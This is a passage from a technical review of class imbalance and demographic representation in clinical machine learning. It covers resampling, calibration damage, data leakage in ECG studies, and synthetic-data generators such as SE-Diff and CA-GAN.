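| White | 1,911,764 | 186,907 | 8.9% |
| Black | 282,815 | 11,745 | 4.0% |
| Asian | 107,879 | 7,154 | 6.2% |
| Hispanic | 99,885 | 2,608 | 2.5% |

Half of the segments in every training set showed fibrillation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One training set had equal numbers from all four ethnic groups, and each of the others had a single group. The team tested all the models on balanced data from other patients.

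Researchers compared three methods: a neural network given the raw signal, a smaller network given only the signal's frequencies, and a random forest given measurements such as how much the time between beats varied. The make-up of the training data affected each method differently.

| Characteristic varied | Raw signal | Frequencies | Measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | best when training and test patients were the same sex | mild effect | almost no effect |
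| Age | mild effect | little effect | large effect |
| Ethnicity | little effect | mixed, worst with Hispanic training data | large effect |
| Body mass index | little effect | little effect | accuracy near 50% with any training set |

The raw-signal network probably picked up differences between men's and women's pulse waves. Even so, its accuracy on test data from both sexes was highest when most or all of the training data came from women, rather than an equal mix of women and men.

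The sex of the training patients had almost no effect on the random forest, but even after training on equal numbers of patients from three age bands, it was right only about half the time on test patients of all ages. The frequency network was right about 70% of the time for severely obese patients and 82% to 87% of the time for the other weight groups, almost regardless of which patients it had trained on. More training data from severely obese patients would therefore probably not have helped it much.

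### Many segments from few patients

The strangest result was that the random forests trained on White patients did best when tested on Black patients, while those trained on Black patients did worst.

The number of patients who supplied the segments could explain this. The team needed five groups of 500 fibrillation segments from Hispanic patients, with no patient in more than one group. Two of the groups each came from a single patient, so those two patients supplied at least 1,000 of the 2,608 segments.

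If segments from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for repeated recordings gives 500 segments from one patient about as much information as two independent segments. Five segments from each of 100 patients would be worth about 167. A model trained on White patients may therefore have learned what fibrillation looks like across many people, while one trained on a smaller group may have learned patterns specific to a few patients.

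Test results also become unstable when all the fibrillation segments in a test group come from one person. A model may get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, which changes its accuracy for that group by up to 50 percentage points. The frequency networks trained on Hispanic patients were about 60% accurate on Asian patients, but the standard deviation between versions trained on different parts of the data was about 40 points, so some versions must have been wrong more often than right.

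Aston and colleagues suggest a different cause, that darker skin weakens the pulse signal. This could make a training set of Black patients noisier, although the team had already removed low-quality segments. Giving every group the same number of patients, as well as the same number of segments, would help separate the two explanations.

The paper's account of the raw-signal network is also inconsistent. Its conclusions describe the network's accuracy as strongly dependent on ethnicity, but accuracy on the separate test patients stayed between about 72% and 80% whichever group the network was trained on. It also reports identical accuracies for the raw-signal network and the random forest when each was trained and checked within a single minority group, which may be a mistake.

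### Equal numbers of men and women

Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, tested the effect of sex balance more directly. They fine-tuned four large pretrained models, two for general time series and two for pulse signals, to estimate heart rate. Women supplied 20%, 50% or 80% of the training segments, while the total number of segments stayed the same.

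The training data came from hospital monitors (MIMIC) or smartphones (BUT-PPG). The team tested each model on both sources and on data from wristbands worn during everyday activities (DaLiA), always with equal numbers of segments from men and women. That makes six combinations of training and test data per model, two of which use the same dataset for both.

For the four models, the 50:50 mix gave the smallest gap between the sexes in two, three, one and one of the six combinations, respectively. That is seven out of 24, and choosing one of the three mixes at random would give about eight. The table shows the gaps for Chronos-2, one of the general models, after training on hospital data. Each figure is the average error for women minus that for men, in beats per minute.

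| Test data | 20% women in training | 50% women | 80% women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital monitors | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| Smartphones | −2.09 | −1.31 | −1.53 |
| Wristbands | +2.87 | +2.99 | +2.63 |

Changing the training mix moved these gaps by less than one beat per minute, while changing the test data moved them by several beats per minute and reversed their direction. All four models made larger errors for women on the wristband data, whatever the training mix. The wristband dataset has few participants, so part of that gap may come from which men and women took part.

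Another option is to keep all the records and give those from the smaller group more weight. Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025), in *FairTune*, tried this with one of the pulse models and the same three datasets, always training on one and testing on another. In their results, weighting narrowed the gap between the sexes in three of the six transfers and widened it in the other three, although their text describes a consistent reduction.

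One of the reductions in the gap between the sexes came with larger errors for both. When the model moved from hospital to smartphone data, weighting cut the gap from 4.9 to 3.8 beats per minute, but the average error rose from 18.7 to 29.6. Weighting also had little imbalance to correct, because women supplied between 51% and 62% of the segments in each dataset. It might do more where one group is very small.

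### Borrowing patients from other hospitals

A hospital with few patients from a demographic group could add records from a hospital with more of them. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with 12 of the 208 hospitals in the eICU dataset. For each hospital, they trained a predictor on 1,000 local patients, added 1,000 from another hospital and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. In a separate test, they added patients from one group at a time.

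Accuracy for a group did not reliably improve with more patients from that group, a larger share of them, or data from a hospital whose patients resembled the local ones. The main exception was a recurrent neural network, one of the study's three model types, for which all three strategies were associated with better accuracy for Black patients. At one hospital, adding data from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy for White and Black patients but nearly always reduced it for patients in the "other" category.

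Many of these changes are based on very few people. About 5% of that hospital's patients were in the "other" category, so a test set of 400 would include about 21 of them. One patient would then change the group's accuracy by almost five percentage points. The team averaged over five splits of the data, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

The problem is worse in their second experiment, which used MIMIC-IV and treated elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. When they added emergency patients to the urgent ones, accuracy at predicting death in hospital fell by 4.2 percentage points for Black patients. But the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so the fall amounts to less than one patient. (Another table in the paper assigns the same fall to the 12 Asian patients.) With so much noise, a real benefit from adding similar patients could easily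 go unnoticed.

Tan and colleagues found a closer link between accuracy and how many patients a predictor flags. For any group,

$$|\text{share flagged}-\text{share with the outcome}|\le 1-\text{accuracy}.$$

If 10% of a group's patients die and the predictor flags 30% of the group as likely to die, at least 20% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Adding another hospital's data tended to improve accuracy for a minority group when it brought these two percentages closer together. This is partly a mathematical necessity, and closer percentages don't ensure that the predictor flags the right patients. To choose a data source this way, a hospital would also first need to know the outcomes of some of its own patients in each group.

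The team also tried recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's predicted risks to match the outcomes of patients it hasn't trained on, in this case 200 patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the best and the worst available hospital.

| Group | Best hospital | Best, recalibrated | Worst hospital | Worst, recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
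| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | −3.4 | −13.0 |

The paper concludes that recalibration improved the worst cases, but it did so only for White patients. The adjustment probably suited them best because they made up most of the 200 patients. If 5% of the 200 were in the "other" category, that group would have only ten patients.

### How resampling works

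Resampling changes how often each class appears during training without collecting new data. In the running example of 10,000 patients, 500 have the condition and 9,500 don't. There are four common ways to balance the two classes.

- Undersampling keeps all 500 cases and a random 500 of the other patients. It discards 9,000 records, including about 720 of the 760 Black patients without the condition.
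- Oversampling draws repeatedly from the 500 cases until there are 9,500 of them, so each appears 19 times on average.
- Class weights leave the data alone but make an error on a case count 19 times as much during training.
- SMOTE makes new cases by interpolation. It picks a case $x_i$, finds its nearest neighbours among the other cases (usually five), chooses one of them, $x_j$, and creates a point on the line between the two:

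$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+u\,(x_j-x_i),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one patient is 50 with a blood pressure of 140 and the other is 60 with 160, the midpoint is a 55-year-old with a blood pressure of 150. Interpolation makes less sense for sex or a diagnosis code, so users have to round such values or choose a variant of SMOTE designed for them.

None of these methods adds new patients, so the Black cases still come from only 40 people. SMOTE can also blur the differences between groups, because 71% of the cases are White and a Black patient's nearest neighbours may well be White.

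Balancing the classes also changes the predicted risks. A well-fitted model trained on data with 19 times as many cases will multiply everyone's predicted odds of having the condition by 19.

| True risk | Predicted risk after balancing |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |

The ranking of the patients stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but a doctor who reads the figures as real risks would be badly misled.

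### What balancing does to clinical predictions

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found almost exactly this pattern in real data. They studied 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant one. Models trained on the original data, and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, all had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80.

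The predicted risks were about right on average without balancing, but balancing made the log-odds of malignancy too high by 1.32 to 1.50. The training data held 2,177 benign tumours and 518 malignant ones, so the excess expected from the class ratio alone is $\ln(2177/518)$, or 1.44.

Balancing helped the models find more cancers at the usual 50% threshold. Without it, the model detected 31% of the cancers and correctly identified 96% of the benign tumours. After balancing, the models detected about 70% to 75% of the cancers but correctly identified roughly three quarters of the benign tumours. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, gave much the same result and kept its risk estimates accurate.

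The inflated risks could lead to unnecessary treatment. Suppose a doctor refers every woman with a predicted risk of at least 30% to a specialist centre. After balancing, a prediction of 30% corresponds to a true risk of only about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues weighed the cancers found against the unnecessary referrals and concluded that, at thresholds of 30% or more, using a balanced model was worse than referring nobody.

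*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and eight types of model. In one dataset, 4% of 45,431 US adults had undiagnosed diabetes. The table gives the results for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

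| Training data | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 |
| Oversampled | 0.83 | 0.162 |
| Undersampled | 0.83 | 0.184 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 |

All three balanced models predicted risk less accurately than giving every adult the average risk of 4%, which would score about 0.038.

Across all the datasets, AUROC typically fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The clearest gain was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling 3.7 million measurements raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, and a milder correction might distort the predicted risks less.

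A review, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), cites a similar result from 1,566 models built on four health databases. In general, oversampling and undersampling did not improve AUROC, and they made the predicted risks too high. These studies reported averages over whole populations, so a method could still help or harm a small group without changing those averages much.

### Can recalibration repair the damage?

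If balancing only multiplies the odds by a known factor, dividing the odds by that factor should undo it. Recalibration is more flexible and learns the correction from data. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve relating predicted risks to real outcomes, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, argues that this makes SMOTE fairly safe. Liu tested two methods based on decision trees on five public datasets, only one of which was medical. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

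| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No balancing | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE with Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE with isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

SMOTE did much less damage in these five datasets than in most of the clinical studies. Four of them had only about two or three ordinary records for each rare one, so there was less imbalance to correct. In the fifth, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because it left only about 50 training records.

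Recalibration made the predicted risks more accurate than those of the model trained on the original data, but it also erased SMOTE's entire gain in AUROC. This was partly because recalibration needs separate data, and Liu reserved 30% of the training records for it. Liu also didn't recalibrate the model trained on the original data, which might have done just as well if recalibrated. The results therefore show that recalibration works, but not that it is worth using SMOTE first.

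Dividing by a known factor did not work for SMOTE in Liu's tests, because interpolation changes what the cases look like as well as how many there are. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites a 2025 simulation study in which recalibration could not always repair the damage from balancing. Tan and colleagues ran into a further problem with small groups. A correction learned mostly from White patients may be wrong for everyone else, and small groups have too few cases to learn a separate correction for each.

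A hospital that wants its predictor to catch more cases should therefore usually train on the original data and lower the threshold. Balancing may still be worth trying when a model is too simple to capture the true pattern of risk, or when only the ranking of patients matters. Realistic synthetic cases change the class proportions in the same way as SMOTE's interpolated ones, so they also inflate the predicted risks.

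A generator trained on balanced data would produce the condition in half of its synthetic patients. That may suit augmentation, but anyone who releases the data as representative of the hospital's patients would have to restore the real proportions, for instance by generating 5 records with the condition for every 95 without it.

### What standards and laws ask for

The STANDING Together recommendations cover diversity in health datasets and clearer reporting of who is in them. Penmetcha and colleagues chose them as a framework for reviewing public pulse datasets because there is no widely accepted tool for judging dataset bias. Their review plan covers whether a dataset reports details such as age, sex, ethnicity, skin tone and body mass index, but not the values themselves. A dataset with two women and eight men could report all of these details and still be a poor source of women's pulse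 waves.

Regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada published principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, turned them into a global reference in 2025. According to Aston and colleagues, the principles reinforce the expectation that datasets be representative and that developers monitor devices after they reach the market.

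Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. These systems include many medical devices. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, so records from Boston alone might not be enough for a device sold in Europe.

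A dataset can be representative without being balanced. The running example's test set matches its population but has only about eight Black patients with the condition, too few to measure how well a model detects the condition in Black patients. Developers who want a reliable estimate of a model's performance in a small group have to recruit extra patients from that group for testing, even if they train the model on data in the population's proportions.

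## Generating extra records of rare conditions

A hospital that can't recruit more patients with a rare condition can train a generator on the records it has and add the generated records to a predictor's training data. The hope is that the predictor will learn more from new records than from the repeated ones that oversampling provides. It's hard to tell from much of the literature whether this works, because small mistakes in the procedure can produce large apparent gains.

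### The procedure

Researchers should first set aside test patients. In the running example, 500 of 10,000 patients have the condition. Holding back a fifth leaves 8,000 patients for training, including 400 with the condition, and 2,000 for testing, including 100 with the condition. All of a patient's records must go into the same set.

The generator then trains only on the 8,000 training patients. With conditional generation, one model can learn from all of them and produce cases on request. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification*, instead trained a GAN on rare heartbeats alone and kept only the generated beats that the discriminator confidently classified as real. Such a filter removes obvious failures but may also remove unusual beats if the discriminator has learned to score typical ones higher.

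Next, the researchers mix the synthetic cases with the real data. Fully balancing the classes in the example would take 7,200 synthetic cases. About 95% of the cases in the mix would then be synthetic, so the generator's errors would have a large effect. In simulations for their paper on class imbalance, Ma and colleagues found that the benefit did not grow steadily as they added cases. Researchers can choose how many to add by setting aside some of the real training patients for validation. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) warns that adding cases, like other kinds of balancing, harms calibration.

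Finally, the predictor faces the 2,000 untouched real patients. The same predictor trained without synthetic records, and again with plain oversampling, provides the comparison.

### Leaks

A leak lets information about the test patients reach the predictor before the test. One common cause is creating synthetic records before splitting the data.

*Optimization of Imminent Labor Prediction Systems in Women with Threatened Preterm Labor* uses electrical signals from the uterus to predict which women will give birth within a week. The dataset had 30 recordings from women who did and 110 from women who didn't. The researchers raised the 30 to 90 using SMOTE, which places each synthetic recording between two real ones. They then split the data at random, keeping a third for testing, so on average about 20 of the 30 early-birth recordings in each test set would be synthetic. Each synthetic recording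 had roughly an 89% chance of being based on at least one real recording used to develop the model, so most of the early-birth test recordings were probably not independent of the development data.

According to *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth*, many studies in this field made the same mistake and overestimated how well their models would work on new patients. The paper's best strategy left the training data unbalanced and had an AUROC of 0.945.

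Test data can also leak through the generator, even if the classifier never trains on a test record. *A Usable GAN-Based Tool for Synthetic ECG Generation in Cardiac Amyloidosis Research* (Speziale, Lomoio and colleagues, 2026) presents a GAN for this rare disease, in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. The team developed it on ordinary heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database and merged the training and test files before training it. A classifier trained on the GAN's output and tested on the standard test file would therefore be tested on beats that the GAN had learned to imitate. The tool could still be useful for other patients. The team plans a sound test comparing unaugmented, oversampled and GAN-augmented data on real ECGs from separate patients.

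### Heartbeats from 47 people

*ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network* (2022) gives the number of beats in each of the five standard classes for the 47 people in the MIT-BIH database.

| Beat type | Beats | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 90,631 | 82.8% |
| Ventricular ectopic (early or stray beat from the lower chambers) | 7,236 | 6.6% |
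| Supraventricular ectopic (early beat from above them) | 2,781 | 2.5% |
| Fusion (normal and ventricular beats combined) | 803 | 0.7% |
| Unknown, including pacemaker beats | 8,043 | 7.3% |

Splitting MIT-BIH's more than 100,000 beats at random puts beats from the same person in both the training and test sets. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 122 papers and found that only a minority dealt properly with practical constraints such as keeping each patient's beats in a single set. The industry standard that recommends MIT-BIH doesn't specify how to split it.

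A model can easily recognise patients from their heartbeats, the same shortcut described earlier for pulse videos. *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms* (2018) describes a classifier that identified which of 23 people in a related database a short stretch of ECG came from. It was right 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing.

The usual remedy is a split that *Inter- and intra- patient ECG heartbeat classification for arrhythmia detection* (2018) attributes to de Chazal and colleagues. It leaves out four recordings and divides the other 44 into two sets of 22. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compares the two approaches using the same type of neural network. The table shows the share of each rare beat type that the network detected.

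| Beat type | Beats split at random | Patients kept apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Fusion | 87.5% | 0.5% |

Leakage may not explain the whole drop. *Development of Interpretable Machine Learning Models to Detect Arrhythmia* (2022) points out that a few types of abnormal beat may come from only one or two patients. If those patients are all in the test set, the model has no examples of those beats to learn from. Classes can also be missing from the test set, as in that study, where the five held-out patients had no beats from three of the classes.

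The 803 fusion beats may likewise come from only a few patients. A GAN can generate thousands more beats from them, but these will mostly be variations on the same patients' beats. If the beats are split at random into training and test sets, the generated data will appear to help because the test set includes those patients.

Song and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.951 for their best single classifier and 0.958 for a combination of classifiers. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of true cases that a model flags and the share of flagged cases that are true.) They split the beats 85 to 15, preserving the proportions of each type, but don't describe keeping each patient's beats in only one of the two sets. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because having the same patients in both sets can inflate them. They also used the 15% to choose between models, which can inflate the scores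 further.

### SE-Diff

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) split their data by patient in *SE-Diff* and obtained some of the more encouraging results. Their model generates a ten-second, 12-lead ECG from a written description. A variational autoencoder compresses each ECG's 60,000 voltages to 512 numbers, and a diffusion model learns to generate those numbers. They trained the model on data from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a collection of 800,035 recordings.

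SE-Diff's training includes a penalty for heartbeats that depart from a simulator of the heart's electrical cycle. The simulator describes the voltage $z$ with the equation

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=(z_0-z)-\sum_{w} h_w\,d_w\,e^{-d_w^2/(2s_w^2)}.$$

The sum covers the five waves of a heartbeat, called P, Q, R, S and T. For each wave $w$, $h_w$ sets the height, $s_w$ the width, and $d_w$ is the distance from that wave's place in the cycle. The term $z_0-z$ pulls the voltage back to its baseline, $z_0$. Another penalty enforces known relations between leads, for example that lead II equals the sum of leads I and III.

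The written description also uses data from other patients. The program finds the three hospital admissions with the most similar diagnoses, drugs and procedures, and a language model turns their ECG findings into a short report that guides the generation.

To test augmentation, Wang and colleagues cut one class in the training data to a tenth the size of the other, then added synthetic ECGs to the smaller class. One task was to distinguish men from women, with men as the smaller class. The other was to distinguish normal rhythm from supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's lower chambers. The rival generators included three diffusion models (SSSD, BeatDiff and DiffuSETS) and a GAN (WGAN). All the tests used balanced sets of real ECGs.

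| Training data | F1, sex | AUROC, sex | F1, tachycardia | AUROC, tachycardia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed real data | 42% | 0.46 | 56% | 0.80 |
| With SSSD | 42% | 0.49 | 56% | 0.81 |
| With WGAN | 42% | 0.49 | 57% | 0.82 |
| With BeatDiff | 44% | 0.51 | 60% | 0.84 |
| With DiffuSETS | 44% | 0.54 | 70% | 0.84 |
| With SE-Diff | 58% | 0.58 | 72% | 0.85 |
| Balanced real data | 62% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.93 |

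On the sex task, SE-Diff closed three quarters of the AUROC gap between skewed and balanced real data. On tachycardia, it closed less than two fifths, and its lead over BeatDiff and DiffuSETS was within the variation between runs. F1 rose by 16 percentage points in both tasks, but lowering the classification threshold alone might have achieved part of that gain. The comparison doesn't include oversampling or class weights, so it doesn't establish whether a generator was necessary.

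The classifier was also weak, with an AUROC for sex of only 0.62 even with balanced real data. It was a small network, and the balanced sets had 200 ECGs per class.

Wang and colleagues created the skew artificially, so the missing real ECGs were available for the balanced reference. The artificial skew probably also helped the generator. They don't describe retraining SE-Diff on the skewed data, so it had apparently learned from a vast number of men's ECGs, while the classifier may have had only about 20. The synthetic ECGs could then give the classifier information about real men whose ECGs were not in its training data. For a disease that is rare everywhere, there would be no such extra data for the generator to learn from.

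### Tests against simple methods

In *Evaluating Synthetic Data Augmentation to Correct for Data Imbalance*, Wahler, Kaabachi and colleagues (2024) compared generators with simple methods on small clinical datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Share in the target class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head and neck surgery | 130 | 22% |
| Colon cancer | 2,969 | 23% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 35% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 38% |

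Researchers compared oversampling and SMOTE with Bayesian networks, CTGAN, the autoencoder TVAE and normalizing flows, which turn random noise into records through reversible steps. For each method, they trained logistic regression and random forest models on 50 random splits and measured F1 on real patients.

No generator significantly outperformed the simple methods on any dataset. On the surgery data, normalizing flows did better than no augmentation, but not significantly better than the simple methods. On the colon cancer data, plain oversampling with logistic regression beat every generator (p < 0.0001), though that p-value is probably too small because the 50 splits reuse the same patients. A modest benefit is still possible, particularly on the surgery data, which has only about 29 patients in the target class. None of these conditions is very rare in its dataset.

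Neural generators did little better in a larger test. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 2,220 trials on 12 datasets, eight of which were large datasets cut down to between 200 and 20,000 training records. The trials compared three neural generators (CTGAN, TVAE and the diffusion model TabDDPM) with SMOTE and other simple generators. In 23 of the 24 pairings of a large dataset with a neural generator, the neural generator never beat the best simple method by more than random variation. The results for predicting stroke, which is rare in its dataset, are typical.

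| Training data | AUROC, 200 records | AUROC, 2,000 records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.745 | 0.808 |
| SMOTE | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| TabDDPM | 0.660 | 0.789 |
| TVAE | 0.625 | 0.778 |
| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.637 |

The simple methods were most consistently better with 2,000 records or more, although Shrivastava had expected their advantage to be greatest on the smallest datasets. The predictors were trained only on synthetic records, so these results don't directly test augmentation. Synthetic records that are too inaccurate to replace real data might still be useful when added to it.

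Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples*, tested augmentation directly and are more positive. They drew samples of 20 to 50,000 records from 13 large health datasets, enlarged them with four generators and tested predictors on real records. Augmentation improved prediction in small samples, sometimes raising AUROC by more than 0.1, but could worsen it in large ones. It helped with samples of up to about 650 records in a simple dataset of insurance claims and about 3,000 in a more complex one of drug side effects. Augmentation was less likely to help when the outcome was rare, which counts against using it for class imbalance, although the team enlarged whole datasets and not just the rare class.

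They then applied the method to seven small datasets, where AUROC rose by an average of 15.55% relative to the original data. This figure is too optimistic. For each dataset, they tried adding from 7 to a million synthetic records with each of the four generators and reported the combination with the highest AUROC on the test patients, but they evaluated the original data only once. If 20 attempts varied randomly around the same true AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would be about 0.09 too high on average. The largest gain, from 0.51 to 0.73, came from a dataset of 92 records.

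One of the seven datasets covers survival after lung cancer surgery. Plain resampling had an AUROC of 0.691 on it, and the best generator had 0.670. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) reports better detection of the rare class on a thoracic surgery dataset with TabSSD, a generator whose strategy a language model designs. Because resampling did so well in Liu and colleagues' test, TabSSD would also need to outperform it before the gain could be attributed to better records.

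The best method may also differ between classes. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) found that using the same augmentation method for all migraine types made predictions worse for the rare ones. Interpolation produced implausible synthetic patients, and some types had too few patients for a neural generator to learn from. The paper recommends choosing the generator for each class based on how many real patients it has.

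### An HIV generator with a memory

Augmentation can't work if the generator drops rare categories. Kuo, Garcia and colleagues tried to prevent this in treatment records from 8,916 people with HIV (*Generating synthetic clinical data that capture class imbalanced distributions*, 2023). An earlier GAN had left out less common drugs and some minority groups because of mode collapse.

They added a fixed-size memory buffer to the GAN. During training, an autoencoder converts real records into sets of features, which the buffer stores. When the buffer is full, the program deletes stored sets at random. To generate a record, the program draws a set of features from the buffer, adds a little noise and passes the result to the generator. Rare patients therefore keep appearing as starting points if the buffer is large enough. If a category makes up 0.1% of records, a buffer holding 1,000 random records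 would contain none from that category 37% of the time, but a buffer of 10,000 would almost always contain at least one.

The new GAN reproduced every category in the real data. Three existing remedies for mode collapse, including using several discriminators, hardly helped. Kuo and colleagues also trained programs to recommend treatments. The program trained on the old GAN's records recommended the same drug combination in 49% of its decisions, while the one trained on the new records made recommendations much closer to those learned from real patients. The team judged this similarity mainly by comparing charts.

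The method preserves the imbalance in the real data, which suits a public release, and the team published the synthetic dataset. To augment a dataset, a user would have to draw rare patients from the buffer more often, and the results would be variations on the same few people. The heart disease predictions in later work by Kuo, Gallego and Jorm showed that including every group isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues chose diffusion for SE-Diff partly because GANs remain prone to mode collapse.

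### What a generator can add without new patients

A generator that has learned only from the training data has no other source of facts about the population. In information theory, if $\theta$ stands for the true population, $D$ for the training data and $S$ for the synthetic records, then

$$I(\theta;D,S)=I(\theta;D),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Adding $S$ to $D$ reveals nothing more about $\theta$. Ma and colleagues, in their paper on fairness, make a similar point and found that augmentation worked less well when the smallest cells had very few real people.

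Predictors rarely extract all the information in their training data. Synthetic records can help by steering a predictor towards assumptions that are true, such as that similar patients have similar risks. Suppose several patients with a rare condition have potassium levels near 6.2 or 6.6, and one healthy patient has 6.4. A flexible predictor might learn two separate zones of high risk. Synthetic cases interpolated around 6.4 would join the zones, which would improve predictions if the healthy patient was a fluke but worsen them if the disease really has two forms. Such smoothing may explain why SMOTE's records slightly outperformed 200 real ones in Shrivastava's stroke data, although the difference was within random variation.

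Liu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the gains came from greater diversity in the synthetic records. In two of the seven datasets, the chosen generator added no measurable diversity, yet AUROC rose by 8.5% and 20%. Chance and the selection of the best result could explain some of these gains.

Generators can also learn from patients without the rare condition. If blood pressure rises with age in the same way for everybody, a conditional generator can learn the slope from all 8,000 training patients in the running example, about 4.5 times as precisely as from the 400 cases. Song and colleagues' GAN couldn't do this because it trained on rare beats alone. But if the disease changes the relationship, the synthetic cases will look too much like patients without the disease.

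A physiological simulator adds knowledge from outside the dataset. When Wang and colleagues removed the simulator penalty from SE-Diff, the average error in heart rate rose from 8.4 to 14.3 beats per minute on MIMIC-IV-ECG and from 8.2 to 14.7 on PTB-XL. They didn't repeat the augmentation test without the simulator, so its contribution to those results is unknown. They also fitted the simulator only to the 20 most common ECG categories, using 200 real beats for each. Training skips the simulator penalty for all other diagnoses, so the penalty doesn't help with the rarest conditions.

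## Generating extra patients from underrepresented groups

A dataset can have too few patients of one ethnicity or sex, whatever their illness. Researchers can generate more of them by the same procedure they use for rare conditions, but here the goal is for a predictor to work about as well for the small group as for the large one. MedEqualizer enlarges small groups so that a generator's output has the right proportions. Other teams enlarge them to improve predictors, and have tried GANs, an autoencoder-style model, Bayesian networks and a commercial language model.

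### CA-GAN

*Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness* (Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues, 2025) presents CA-GAN, a GAN for intensive care time series. The paper's main dataset has 461 Black and 3,731 White patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Each patient's record has 44 variables, such as heart rate and blood sodium, at 15 time points four hours apart.

Both the generator and the discriminator receive the patient's ethnicity as an input. The discriminator therefore compares each record with those of real patients of the same ethnicity, and the generator can produce records for whichever group is specified, Black or White.

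The networks then train on all 4,192 patients. Much of what links one vital sign to another is the same in everybody, so the generator can learn it from White patients too. SMOTE and an older GAN, which Marchesi and colleagues used for comparison, learned from the Black patients alone, and the older GAN suffered mode collapse. CA-GAN's training also includes a penalty on the correlation $r$ between each pair of variables $i$ and $j$:

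$$\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i}\big|r^{\text{syn}}_{ij}-r^{\text{real}}_{ij}\big|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As written, the formula doesn't separate the groups. Since 89% of the patients are White, it does little to preserve a relationship that exists only in Black patients.

After training, the user has the model generate synthetic Black patients until the groups are equal in size. Balancing the whole sepsis dataset takes 3,270 synthetic patients, about seven for each real Black patient.

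The synthetic records were realistic on most variables. CA-GAN and SMOTE matched the real distributions about equally well on the sepsis dataset, and CA-GAN did better on the dataset of patients with low blood pressure. For measurements that are usually low but occasionally very high, such as bilirubin, all the methods tended to produce values too close to the median. This matters because the extreme values often belong to the sickest patients.

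### The lactate test

To test fairness, the team trained a random forest to predict whether a patient's last lactate reading would be above a clinical threshold. They kept a set of real patients out of the generator's training data, then ran the generator five times. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Test patients | Real training data | With synthetic Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.569 | 0.620 |
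| White | 0.652 | 0.643 |
| All | 0.611 | 0.629 |
| Gap between groups | 0.083 | 0.025 |

The gap in prediction performance between Black and White patients shrank significantly (p = 0.024), mostly because predictions for Black patients improved. Predictions for White patients got worse, but by less than the variation between runs. Even after augmentation, the predictor was not much better than guessing for either group.

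The five runs all used the same test set, so they measure how much the result varies with the generator's random seed, but not with the choice of test patients. If the test set held a fifth of the 461 Black patients, or about 92, an AUROC of about 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.06, slightly more than the gain of 0.051. Scoring the same patients before and after augmentation cancels some of that error, but the gain could still be noticeably different with another 92 patients. All the patients also came from the Boston hospital.

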